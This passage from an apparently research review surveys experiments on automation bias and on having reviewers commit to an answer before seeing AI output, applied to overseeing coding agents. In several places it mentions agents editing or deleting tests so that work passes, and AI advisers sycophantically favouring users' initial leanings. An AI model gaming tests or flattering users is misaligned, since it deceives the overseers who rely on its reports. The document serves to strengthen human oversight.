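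If every departure from the model's answer counts as a flag, people who answered first flagged 62% of the model's errors, while those who always saw its answer flagged 72%. The two groups also flagged 4% and 6% of its correct answers, respectively. Answering first therefore made people flag less overall in this experiment, which is the opposite of what its supporters would expect. The percentages for errors are less certain than those for correct answers because the model made only three errors per person in each condition.

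An interface that alerts reviewers only when they disagree with the AI saves time, but it misses errors that both make, because agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct. The same face pair can mislead both a person and a model, and the billing reviewer and the coding agent could both misread an ambiguous rounding rule in the specification.

### When everyone answers first

In some well-known designs, every participant answers first, so the results can show how much over-reliance remains afterwards but not what effect answering first had.

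In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people for a preregistered experiment on advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw the model's advice and answered again. Bo and colleagues chose this order because they feared paid online workers would otherwise not engage with the questions, which would make over-reliance look artificially high.

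The study compared plain advice with three variations. One added a reminder to verify the information, another highlighted words the model was unsure of, and the third gave the reasoning without stating the answer. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Logic questions | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice |
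|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

People who worked out their own answer before seeing plain but unhelpful advice still switched to the advice more than half the time. The questions were very hard, and only 36% of participants' first answers were right, so they had little reason to trust themselves. Some switches did no harm because they replaced one wrong answer with another. Even so, answering first was not enough to keep people from following bad advice.

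The reminder to verify was the only variation that reliably improved the ratio of good to bad reliance, and it did so only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues did not correct for making several comparisons, so this result may be due to chance. They also doubt that a fixed reminder would keep working once people had seen it many times. With the other two variations, people followed bad advice less often, but they seem to have followed good advice less often too.

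After seeing the advice, participants got 46.1% of the logic questions right. They would have got 62.1% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever their first answer or the model's was correct, so they lost much of the value of having two answers when choosing between them.

Newer studies still collect a first answer from every participant. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants gave an initial judgement and a confidence rating before the AI either advised them or declined to. Researchers like this design because it shows who changed their mind. But it also means that participants in every condition commit to an answer first, so reviewers of this literature have to check whether a study tested the effect of answering first or only included it in the procedure.

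### Confidence and "I don't know"

Recording an expectation should improve overseers' calibration as well as their decisions, but there is little evidence on calibration. Bo and colleagues asked people to rate their certainty from 1 to 5 before and after seeing the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people chose wrongly between their own answer and the model's than when they chose correctly. Recording a first answer and confidence rating evidently did not stop people from becoming surer of their mistakes. However, these ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate a Brier score.

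Experiments in which AI advice is available from the start suggest that answering first might preserve people's willingness to say they don't know. In Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants answered questions about obscure film details and could always decline. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically. When no money was at stake, this advice reduced the rate of declining from 35% to 1%.

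One of the experiments also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, access to the AI raised the average confidence rating from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones made those with the AI more accurate, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it.

A form that asks for a first answer could record an "I don't know" that the reviewer would no longer give after seeing the AI's advice. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this, since nobody in their AI groups had to answer before advice became available. Any such form should accept "I don't know" as an entry, because a reviewer who has to guess, and then defends the guess, is worse off than one who admits to having no view.

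### Newer trials in other settings

*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial with 70 clinicians solving diagnostic cases, compared seeing the AI's opinion first with giving one's own assessment first. In both orders, the clinician and a customised version of GPT each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85% and those who gave their own assessment first averaged 82%, but the difference was not significant. Clinicians using traditional resources averaged 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%.

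This is better evidence about professionals than the online experiments, and it does not support answering first. However, the AI outperformed the clinicians, so trusting it was usually right. The shared summary may also have reduced the effect of the order, because every clinician saw both opinions before making the final decision.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites another negative result, from an experiment with a sample of 373 on predicting violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort. Such people also gained less on the harder measure in the meal experiment.

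Overseers of language models usually review something longer than a diagnosis or a yes-or-no verdict. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

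Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. But participants believed the what-if question helped them more, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a procedure. The what-if question is the closest of these exercises to a forecast, because participants had to consider what the AI's output would be under different conditions. That it worked less well is weak evidence against forecasts, though participants didn't have to state a probability or check whether they were right.

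In October 2026, *Trusting the Tool* tested a commit-first step on a language model reviewer, deepseek-chat. The model looked for security flaws in code with the help of notes from an automatic code analyser, some of which the researchers had falsified. In the commit-first version, it gave a verdict without the notes and then reconsidered with them. This raised accuracy by 5 percentage points when the notes were true, and no other strategy tested made true notes measurably useful. It also added 5 points when the notes falsely stated that a missing safety check existed, but that gain was too small to rely on. Asking the model instead to check each note against the code raised accuracy under false notes from 59% to 72%. Most of that gain held up in a later test on 300 new pairs of functions, though the later test did not include the commit-first step. In the original test, combining the two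 steps raised accuracy under false notes by only 6 points, less than checking the notes did alone. For a company that uses AI to review AI, having the reviewing model check each of the agent's claims looks more promising than having it commit first. The result is weak evidence about people, who tire and defend their pride in ways a model may not.

### From the experiments to AI oversight

Most of the participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Agudo and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike when using risk-prediction systems. But *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on tutoring decisions, and the online participants over-relied on the AI more in most of the conditions that offered its suggestions. With skilled reviewers, answering first may have less over-reliance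 to correct, but their first answers may be better and so more worth keeping.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) see this as a general weakness of research on AI advice. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, they examined 37 user studies and criticised the field for vague task descriptions, tasks without a realistic context and too little testing with the people who would use the systems. They suspect that these gaps explain many of the contradictory findings, including the disagreement over whether experts show automation bias.

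The sessions were also short. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and the median participant in the GPT-4o experiment finished in under 10, which is too little time for automation complacency to develop. Participants are alert, new to the AI and aware that someone is studying them. Only 17% of participants in the first courtroom experiment endorsed the wrong verdict, whereas officials who use RisCanvi reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time. Answering first might help more after months of routine work, when it would force a bored reviewer to look at the task, but it might equally have become a reflex by then.

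AI errors were also much more common in these experiments than severe misbehaviour is among coding agents. The AI was wrong 25% of the time in the meal experiment, 33% in the courtroom and 50% on the logic questions, while Transluce counted severe misbehaviour in roughly 2% of coding-agent sessions. Errors were frequent in the experiments because researchers need enough of them to analyse, but this also favours any procedure that makes people more sceptical.

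Which approach is more accurate depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose, as the meal experiment's results imply, that people who saw the AI's suggestion at once chose correctly 72% of the time when it was right and 8% when it was wrong, compared with 67% and 27% with the forcing designs. At the experiment's error rate of 25%, the two approaches are about equally accurate. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, accuracy would be about 71% with immediate suggestions and 66% with forcing. People would probably behave differently with a more reliable AI, so this is only an illustration. The forcing designs could still be worthwhile if missing a wrong answer did far more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might when checking for security flaws.

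*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that varying how much detail an AI gave with its advice changed how often people agreed with it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Answering first may likewise make people agree with the AI less often without improving their judgement.

Finally, participants in most of these experiments judged one short answer at a time, with the evidence in front of them. The results are therefore little evidence of whether answering first would help the billing reviewer notice an edited test among several hundred steps.

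None of the experiments asked people to forecast what the AI would do and then compared them with people who made no forecast. The first courtroom experiment came closest. Before the cases began, Agudo and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that the AI would assess guilt adequately. Both groups answered, so there was no comparison group, and the question was about the AI in general, not its verdict on a particular case. The researchers dropped the question from their second experiment because the ratings had not affected the results.

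## Experiments on revising or combining the first answer

Most of the experiments described so far let people revise their first answer after seeing the AI's, and Agudo and colleagues' participants lost most of the benefit of judging first when they revised. A company could instead combine the two answers by a formula or pass disagreements to another person.

### How far people move towards advice

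Psychologists who study advice usually ask people to estimate a number, show them someone else's estimate and then ask for a final one. They measure how far each person moved with the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that an orange has 100 calories, sees an adviser's estimate of 60 and settles on 88. They have moved 12 of the 40 calories towards the advice, so they gave it a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. If the two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, a weight of about 0.5 is best, because averaging partly cancels errors in opposite directions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that people typically move only about 30% of the way, and so give their own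 view too much weight.

People seem to give advice more weight when it comes from a machine. The same review cites an average weight of about 0.45 for advice from algorithms, and 0.54 among general practitioners judging cancer risk with an AI. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw recommendations from two AI systems and then revised their forecast. The final forecasts put a weight of 0.35 on the person's own first forecast and 0.37 and 0.28 on the two AIs' recommendations, which is close to an equal split.

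Giving the two answers equal weight still relies too little on the AI when it is much more accurate than the person. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans each saw 160 photographs of faces. For each one, they stated the probability that the person pictured was over 21, saw an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could then change their estimate. They left it unchanged in 78.6% of 60,252 cases, often reasonably, because the AI had agreed with them. But if any probability above 50% counts as a verdict of "over 21", their accuracy rose only from 61.8% to 66.2%, while the AI's was 76.3%. They gained less than a third of what they would have gained by copying the AI every time.

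Participants changed their estimates most when the AI flatly contradicted them. Those who had put the chance at 10% or less and then saw "Over 21" raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8%, while those who had started just below 50% moved by only about 8 points. The pattern was much the same whether the AI was right or wrong, and telling half the participants how accurate it was made little difference. People evidently can revise a confident first answer, but these participants did not favour good advice over bad when they did so.

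The first beliefs were also poor probability estimates. The median participant's Brier score was 0.267, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% for every face. Every participant recorded a first belief, so the experiment can't show whether recording one helped or hurt.

### Withholding an opinion

If people hold too firmly to their own view, they might do better without forming one. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested this in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* by asking students to estimate the calories in various foods. In the first experiment, one group recorded an estimate, saw five estimates from earlier participants and then gave a final answer. The other group saw a letter in place of the food's name, along with six estimates from people who had known what the food was.

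| Average error of the estimate based on advice | Knew the food | Did not know the food |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (those who knew the food recorded an estimate first) | 76.2 | 66.0 |
| Experiment 2 (nobody recorded an estimate first) | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| Experiment 3 (nobody recorded an estimate first) | 78.2 | 63.9 |

Students who didn't know what they were estimating were more accurate in all three experiments. In the first, those who knew the food kept their original estimate 52.5% of the time. They had six opinions, counting their own, but were only about as accurate as an average of two. Averaging all six would have cut their error to 55.2.

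Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel attribute this to people knowing the reasons for their own estimate but not for anyone else's, which makes their own seem better supported. They doubt that a wish to be consistent explains it, since the students worked alone on neutral questions and earned money for accuracy. An AI agent that explains its work gives its reasons, which may be part of why people weight machines more heavily.

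These results count against committing first, though less than they appear to. Students who knew the food did about as badly when they recorded an estimate (76.2) as when they didn't (76.0). The two figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the harm came from having an opinion rather than from writing it down. A billing reviewer who reads the task description will probably form a view of the bug whether or not they have to record it.

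The third experiment put the advice first. The students gave an estimate based only on advice, then learned what the food was and could revise. Their average error was 66.2, still well below the 78.2 of those who had known the food all along. An overseer could copy this by studying the AI's answer before the task, but would lose the independence that makes a check worth having. The students also had five or six advisers, each about as good as they were, whose errors tended to cancel out. The billing reviewer has one agent, and averaging doesn't remove a deleted assertion, because it isn't a random error. A reviewer who didn't know what the code was for could hardly find the deletion.

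*When guessing what another person would say is better* (2012) recommends the milder remedy of taking another person's perspective when using advice. A reviewer who did this could still record a first answer but judge the AI's answer less defensively.

The students' confidence did not indicate how accurate they were. In the first experiment, students who knew the food estimated a 56% chance that they were within 15% of the truth, compared with 47% for the more accurate students who didn't know it.

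### Sending disagreements to a second person

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which no one is asked to revise their answer. A person and an AI answer the same question independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also answers independently, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, in which 1,229 people had made more than 41,000 decisions about 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews, judging headlines, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers simulated the procedure rather than having people use it, by taking answers that people had given without AI, pairing them in every possible way and calculating what the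 tree would have decided. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points in the pooled data. In four of the datasets, some people also saw explanations of the AI's advice, under 16 different arrangements. The tree was clearly more accurate than people in 11 of these arrangements and less accurate in three. Those three were all in the hotel-review task, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

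The extra accuracy requires extra work. Berger and colleagues report that the tree needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, although the lowest rate in their supplementary figures is 20%, for experienced endoscopists. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the tree was 5.6 to 17 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the tiebreaker was from the most accurate third of participants, but 1 to 3.3 points less accurate when the tiebreaker was from the least accurate third. A company using this method should therefore reserve its best reviewers for cases of disagreement.

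### What the 4.45 points compare

Whether this result is evidence that people should answer before seeing the AI's output depends on what the people who received advice had done beforehand, which varied.

| When the advised people recorded their own answer | Datasets | Tree's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| Just before seeing the advice | Rearrest, deepfakes, one on skin cancer | 4.6 to 5.8 |
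| In an earlier phase or session | The other on skin cancer, two on bowel lesions | 1.1 to 3.3 |
| Never | Hotel, beer and book reviews, headlines | 0.2 to 6.6 |

In the top row, both procedures began with a first answer, so the tree's advantage there comes from having someone else settle disagreements. This suggests that people are poor judges of their own disagreements with a machine. In the bottom row, the tree adds both an independent first answer and a second person to ordinary advice. None of the rows isolates the effect of answering first.

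The rearrest experiment does include such a test, because it also had a group who saw the AI's prediction from the start. Its original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between that group and the people who answered first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the data and separated the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall from the loss from following it on the wrong cases. Answering first reduced the loss from the overall rate but slightly increased the loss from choosing the wrong cases. The latter matters more for oversight, because an overseer mainly needs to tell good output from bad.

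### Higher accuracy with fewer errors caught

To calculate the tree's accuracy, suppose the question has two possible answers, each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways.

| What happens | Probability | With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The first person and the AI are both right | h × a | 0.560 |
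| The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the tiebreaker is right | h × (1 − a) × h | 0.098 |
| The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the tiebreaker is right | (1 − h) × a × h | 0.168 |
| Total | | 0.826 |

The tree is right 82.6% of the time, more often than the person (70%) or the AI (80%). But when the AI is wrong, the tree rejects the AI's answer only if both people are right, which has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance. One person working alone would be right in 70% of those cases, so adding a second person makes the system worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

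Other rules strike a different balance. The next table uses the same accuracies. For the person who revises, it also uses the averages across Berger and colleagues' datasets, where people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

| Who decides | Right when the AI is wrong | Right when the AI is right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
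| The AI alone | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| One person who never sees the AI's answer | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One person who answers first, then revises | 56% | 80% | 75% |
| The confirmation tree | 49% | 91% | 83% |
| Two people, either of whom can overrule the AI | 91% | 49% | 57% |

The most accurate rule overall catches the fewest AI errors of any rule that involves a person. The rule that catches the most errors is the least accurate overall because it also rejects half of the AI's correct answers. A company has to decide whether missing errors or rejecting correct answers is worse before it can say which procedure is better.

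The real data show the same conflict, because people's reluctance to change their first answer made them reject more good advice and more bad advice than tiebreakers did. When the AI disagreed with the first person and was right, tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people revising their own answers. When it disagreed and was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people revising their own. The AI disagreed and was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13, so the tree gained roughly eight correct decisions per 100 cases and lost about four.

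The 34% and 80% figures are less reliable than they look. In the four datasets where advised people never recorded a first answer, Berger and colleagues had to infer who changed their mind by comparing separate groups. Where everyone in the unaided group agreed with the AI, they counted the rate of accepting advice as zero, which may make people seem less willing to accept advice than they were.

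The tiebreakers' 47% is also well below the 70% in the worked example, which assumes that people do equally well whether the AI is right or wrong. In practice, people often get the same cases wrong as the AI. In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show that the method gains less as human and AI errors become more alike. If people and the AI make nearly identical decisions, the method can't be more accurate than both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people. When their errors are less alike, it compares well with such a vote. Across six datasets, it was up to 10 points more accurate than the vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

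Coding agents raise a further problem, because they seldom misbehave severely. Compared with simply accepting the AI's answer, the tree helps when the AI is wrong and both people are right, and harms when the AI is right and both people are wrong. It comes out ahead only if

(1 − a) × h² > a × (1 − h)²

If the AI is right 98% of the time, each reviewer has to be right more than 87.5% of the time for the tree to fix more answers than it spoils. With reviewers who are right 70% of the time, the tree would overturn nine correct answers for every wrong one it fixed, and it would miss 51% of the wrong answers.

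For the billing log, a second independent vote is probably the wrong way to settle an objection. A reviewer who says that the agent edited a test can point to the line, and the second reader can look at it. Berger and colleagues' tiebreakers had nothing like this to check, since they were other participants who had answered the same question. A rule that any specific objection holds up the change until someone has examined it would preserve the reviewer's catches but require more second readings. The companion paper suggests another adjustment, tuning the AI to favour one kind of error over the other. A company that uses an AI monitor alongside its reviewers could set the monitor to raise alarms more readily.

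### Correct first answers that the AI overturned

Averages can also hide harm when people revise their own answers. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they estimated the percentages again with an AI's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, the experts judged half the images against a ten-second countdown.

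With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. However, one kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so whether an estimate reaches 25% often matters most. By this measure, the experts followed the AI from a correct first judgement to a wrong one 38 times in 560, and from a wrong one to a correct one only 29 times.

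Both results can hold at once. Suppose the true figure is 20%, an expert first says 10%, the AI says 30% and the expert settles on 26%. The error has shrunk from 10 points to 6, but the estimate is now above the minimum for a test that the sample can't support. An overseer who measured only the average error would report an improvement and miss that the sample now wrongly seems fit for the test.

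Rosbach and colleagues found automation bias in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. The 560 include all the cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the chance that bad advice overturned a correct judgement must have been higher. But some of the 38 changes may not have been due to the AI, because people sometimes change a difficult estimate when they repeat it two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI for comparison. After two weeks, the experts were also not defending an answer they had just written down. They gave the AI's prediction nearly as much weight (0.44) as their own earlier estimate (0.55), and the weights were almost equal under a countdown. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgements for bad advice more often, but it did make their estimates less accurate.

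A company could count such cases among its own reviewers if it kept their original answers on file.

### Who should see the first answer

The AI should probably not see the reviewer's first answer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advisers were more likely to raise a consideration when it favoured the user's initial leaning. The advice still brought people's choices closer together overall, so it was not mere flattery. But a reviewer who types "I think the total should be 90.00" and then asks the agent to check may get mainly reasons to agree. The form for first answers should be stored where the agent can't read it.

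A second opinion should not depend on the reviewer asking for one. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants rarely admitted to not knowing once they had AI advice, and reviewers who have seen a confident explanation may no longer feel unsure enough to call a colleague. Software that compares the two answers will call one however sure the reviewer feels.

Software can do this easily when each answer is a diagnosis or a yes or no. A reviewer's sketch of a bug fix is harder to compare with several hundred steps of work, unless the reviewer breaks the sketch into statements that a program can check, such as "No test needs to change." If the agent has changed a test, the program can send the log to a second reader before anyone is persuaded by the agent's closing message.

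## Classroom and memory experiments on predicting before learning

A reviewer who catches an AI model editing a test today may still underestimate how much cheating to expect next month. Science students can similarly watch an experiment, accept the explanation and keep their old ideas. Many teachers therefore ask students to predict the result first, and researchers have tested whether this helps students learn from the experiment.

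### Predict, observe, explain

In predict-observe-explain teaching, students record what they think an experiment will show, watch it, and explain any difference between their prediction and the result. Gunstone and White (1981), in *Understanding of gravity*, used the procedure to find out what first-year physics students at Monash University in Australia understood before university teaching had affected them. They credited the procedure to researchers at the University of Pittsburgh. A wrong prediction can reveal a mistaken idea that the student would otherwise never have mentioned.

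*Classroom demonstrations* (Crouch, Fagen and colleagues, 2004) tested whether predicting also helps students learn. The study took place in an introductory physics course of 133 premedical students at Harvard, which met each week in small sections. It used seven demonstrations, including one that compared how long balls took to travel along two tracks with the same start and finish, one of which dipped in the middle. Each week, some sections watched the demonstration and heard an explanation, some recorded a prediction first, some recorded a prediction and also discussed the result with classmates, and some saw no demonstration. The sections rotated between these arrangements. At the end of the semester, 122 students took a test that described the same situations and asked what would happen and why.

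| | No demonstration | Watched | Predicted, then watched | Predicted, watched and discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 61% | 70% | 77% | 82% |
| Correct explanation | 22% | 24% | 30% | 32% |
| Average class time | 0 minutes | 11 minutes | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |

Students who only watched were hardly better at explaining the physics than students who had seen nothing. Those who predicted first did better on both measures than the students who had seen nothing, even though only 26% of their predictions were right. Predicting took just two extra minutes.

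However, the significance tests compare each group with the students who saw no demonstration. Every reviewer reads the log, so the relevant comparison for overseers is between students who predicted and students who only watched. Those who predicted scored 7 percentage points higher on outcomes and 6 points higher on explanations. A simple calculation that treats every answer as independent suggests that either difference could be due to chance, so the evidence for predicting is weaker than it appears from the table.

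Some lab classes follow the same steps with no measurable gain in students' knowledge of physics. In *Seeing the real world*, Smith and Holmes (2017) suggest possible explanations, which they hope other researchers will test. In these "verification labs", students confirm something the lecture has already covered. They usually get their prediction by putting numbers into a formula from the course, whereas students watching a demonstration have to use their own ideas, which the result can then contradict. Lab students also have to manage equipment, data and teamwork, which leaves less attention for the physics.

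If they are right about the source of the prediction, a reviewer who copies "2%" from a company table of past rates may learn little when the agent does edit a test, because the number wasn't the reviewer's own view of the agent. The past rate may still be the better forecast, so a form could supply it and have the reviewer explain what about this task makes an edit more or less likely.

*Not all Active Learning is Equal* (Carvalho, Manke and Koedinger, 2018) compared two kinds of homework done by the same 75 social psychology students. In one, they read about experiments and answered questions on the text. In the other, they predicted each experiment's result, explained their prediction, saw a graph of the result and explained the result. They did better on exams after the prediction homework, which took them 31 minutes on average, compared with 53 for the reading homework.

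But they did no better on the exam questions written specifically about the homework topics, where a benefit should have been easiest to find. Unlike the reading homework, the prediction homework also made students produce their own explanations and gave them feedback. Carvalho and colleagues' result therefore supports the combination of predicting, explaining and receiving feedback, and predicting may have contributed little to the benefit.

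### Stating an expectation before or after the answer

*Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information* (Brod, Greve and colleagues, 2022) uses a comparison that fits overseers much better. Participants always stated an expectation, but sometimes only after seeing the answer. A billing reviewer could likewise write "2%" before opening the log, or read the log and then write "I would have said 2%."

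In the first experiment, 23 students aged 10 to 14 studied 90 numerical facts, such as how many out of 10 animal species are insects. For half the facts, the students predicted the number and then saw the correct one. For the other half, they saw the correct number and then marked what they would have predicted. They spent the same total time looking at the facts either way. After each set of 45, they tried to recall the correct numbers.

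Students' expectations were 2.36 away from the truth on average when they stated them before seeing the answer, but only 1.63 away when they saw the answer first and then said what they would have expected. Hindsight bias therefore brought their supposed predictions almost a third closer to the answer. Easier facts are an unlikely explanation, because the same students did both tasks and the researchers varied which facts were used in each.

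This is probably the experiment's most useful result for overseers. If a company asked reviewers what they had expected after they read each log, many would give answers closer to what happened than their original expectations were. Calibration scores based on those answers would make the reviewers look better than they were.

The memory results were less clear. Students recalled about as many facts when they predicted first as when they stated their expectation after seeing the answer, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .330). The order did affect which facts they recalled. Recall fell steadily with the answer's distance from their expectation when they stated it afterwards. When they predicted first, they recalled the least and most surprising answers well, and those in between less well.

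A second version of the analysis, which allowed for this U-shape, implies that predicting first lowered the odds of recalling a moderately surprising answer by about a fifth. Students seem to have remembered the big surprises better and the smaller ones somewhat worse. An overseer might welcome this if the worst misbehaviour is also the most surprising, but a slow rise in minor misbehaviour would be easier to forget.

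Hindsight bias also complicates the comparison. The researchers measured surprise by the distance between the expectation and the answer, and students who had already seen the answer tended to report expectations closer to it. They may have done this most for the facts they absorbed easily. The facts that still looked very surprising would then be the ones they had failed to absorb, and poor recall of those facts would be weak evidence of a benefit from predicting. Brod and colleagues adjusted for differences in average surprise, but that doesn't remove this problem.

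The experiment was also smaller than planned, because a Covid lockdown ended it early. In a second experiment, 28 university students predicted all 90 facts and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The U-shape appeared again, and was stronger for predictions made with more confidence. Nobody in this experiment stated an expectation afterwards, so it confirms the pattern only among people who predict.

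Brod and colleagues suspected that surprise makes people pay more attention to the answer. To test this, they measured participants' pupil size, because pupils widen briefly when people are surprised. Wider pupils were linked to better recall only in the second experiment, and only when the answer was at least 6 away from the prediction.

The researchers then reanalysed the second experiment 1,000 times, each time using a random 45 facts per person to match the number in the first. The link was statistically significant in 260 of those runs, so the first experiment could easily have missed it. This explains why the results conflict, but it doesn't settle whether the link is real, because the positive result still comes from 28 people with no comparison group.

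### What earlier experiments add

*Predicting as a learning strategy* (Brod, 2021) reviews earlier experiments on predicting before learning. In a geography experiment, people's pupils widened at an unexpected answer if they had predicted first, but not if they stated their expectation after seeing the answer. In another, people remembered unexpected football results better when they had predicted the matches. A third experiment compared predicting a numerical fact with thinking of a related example, such as a migratory bird. Predicting made people more curious about the answer, but they remembered no more overall.

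Brod also distinguishes predicting from guessing. People who predict know something about the subject and have at least some confidence in their answer, whereas people who guess have almost no confidence, so a wrong guess hardly surprises them. By this account, a reviewer who has never worked with an agent would learn less from a wrong prediction than one who thought they understood the agent. Guessing can still help memory, apparently because searching for an answer brings related ideas to mind.

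The hypercorrection effect, the tendency to correct confident errors more often than hesitant ones, also seems to show that wrong predictions help people learn. In the original experiment (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2001), people answered trivia questions, rated their confidence and saw the correct answers. Five minutes later, they were better at recalling the correct answers to questions they had got wrong with high confidence than to those they had got wrong with low confidence. In another experiment, people also remembered the colour of the correct answer's text better when it corrected a confident error, which suggests that surprise made them pay closer attention.

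As Brod points out, these studies had no group that saw the correct answers without first giving their own. The effect might be just as strong if people reported their belief and confidence after seeing the correct answer. The experiments show that people learn more from some wrong answers than from others, but they don't show that recording an answer first caused any of the learning.

Hypercorrection is also hard to apply to forecasts. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia should drop the belief on learning that it is Canberra. But a reviewer who gave a 2% chance of an edited test and then finds one has not made that kind of error, and if the 2% was based on many earlier logs, it should hardly change. A vivid memory of one bad log could push the next forecast far too high, so better memory for surprises might make a reviewer's calibration worse. The full written record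 would help because it also contains the uneventful logs that the reviewer has forgotten.

### Better memory for confirmed predictions

*Accurate Predictions Facilitate Robust Memory Encoding Independently From Stimulus Probability* (Huang, Furness and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from large errors. Its two experiments, with 37 and 95 people, used a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. Participants first practised the game, then looked at unfinished games while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers treated the empty squares a person looked at as that person's predictions of the next move.

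A computer immediately chose the next move based on the participant's eye movements. It could show a move the participant had or had not predicted, and separately vary how likely a good player was to make that move. Separating the two matters because people usually predict likely events, so in most experiments the correctly predicted events also tend to be unremarkable. After eight boards and a short distracting task, participants saw the boards again and tried to recall each move.

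Participants recalled 49% of the moves in the first experiment and 55% in the second. In both experiments, they remembered likely moves better, and they remembered a move better if they had predicted it, whether or not it was likely. The researchers looked for a U-shape like the one Brod and colleagues found, but saw no sign that recall improved again when a prediction was badly wrong.

In both sets of experiments, people remembered confirmed predictions well. The results for large errors differed, and several differences between the experiments might explain why. Huang and colleagues' participants made their predictions by looking at squares and never had to state one. Their predictions also failed about half the time, which may have made failure unremarkable. Huang and colleagues doubt this explanation because an earlier experiment with a similar balance of right and wrong predictions did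 find a benefit. They also note that people learned nothing new about the game's rules or rewards from a wrong prediction.

A reviewer who sees an edited test learns something new about the agent, so the reviewer's situation may be closer to the experiments in which errors helped. Huang and colleagues' experiments show that being badly wrong doesn't always improve memory, but they don't show that predicting harms it, because they had no comparison group that only watched.

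### Predicting while choosing what to test

Red-teamers and evaluators choose their own tests, unlike the students in these experiments. *Now They See the Point* (Schunn and O'Malley, 2000) studied a similar situation. Undergraduates used a simulated psychology laboratory to test theories of why people remember more when they spread out their study sessions. They could vary six factors, such as the delay before a memory test, and run as many experiments as they liked in 40 minutes. Half had to predict the numerical results of each experiment before seeing them.

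In the first study, which recruited 56 students, 31% of those who made predictions began their final report with the theories they were supposed to be testing, compared with 8% of the others. The experiments chosen by students who predicted were also more relevant. The second study recruited 69 students and gave them only one theory to test. Predicting again made students' experiments more relevant, but those who predicted ran far fewer (6.4 on average, compared with 11.7) and reached correct conclusions about fewer of the six factors (3.2, compared with 3.8).

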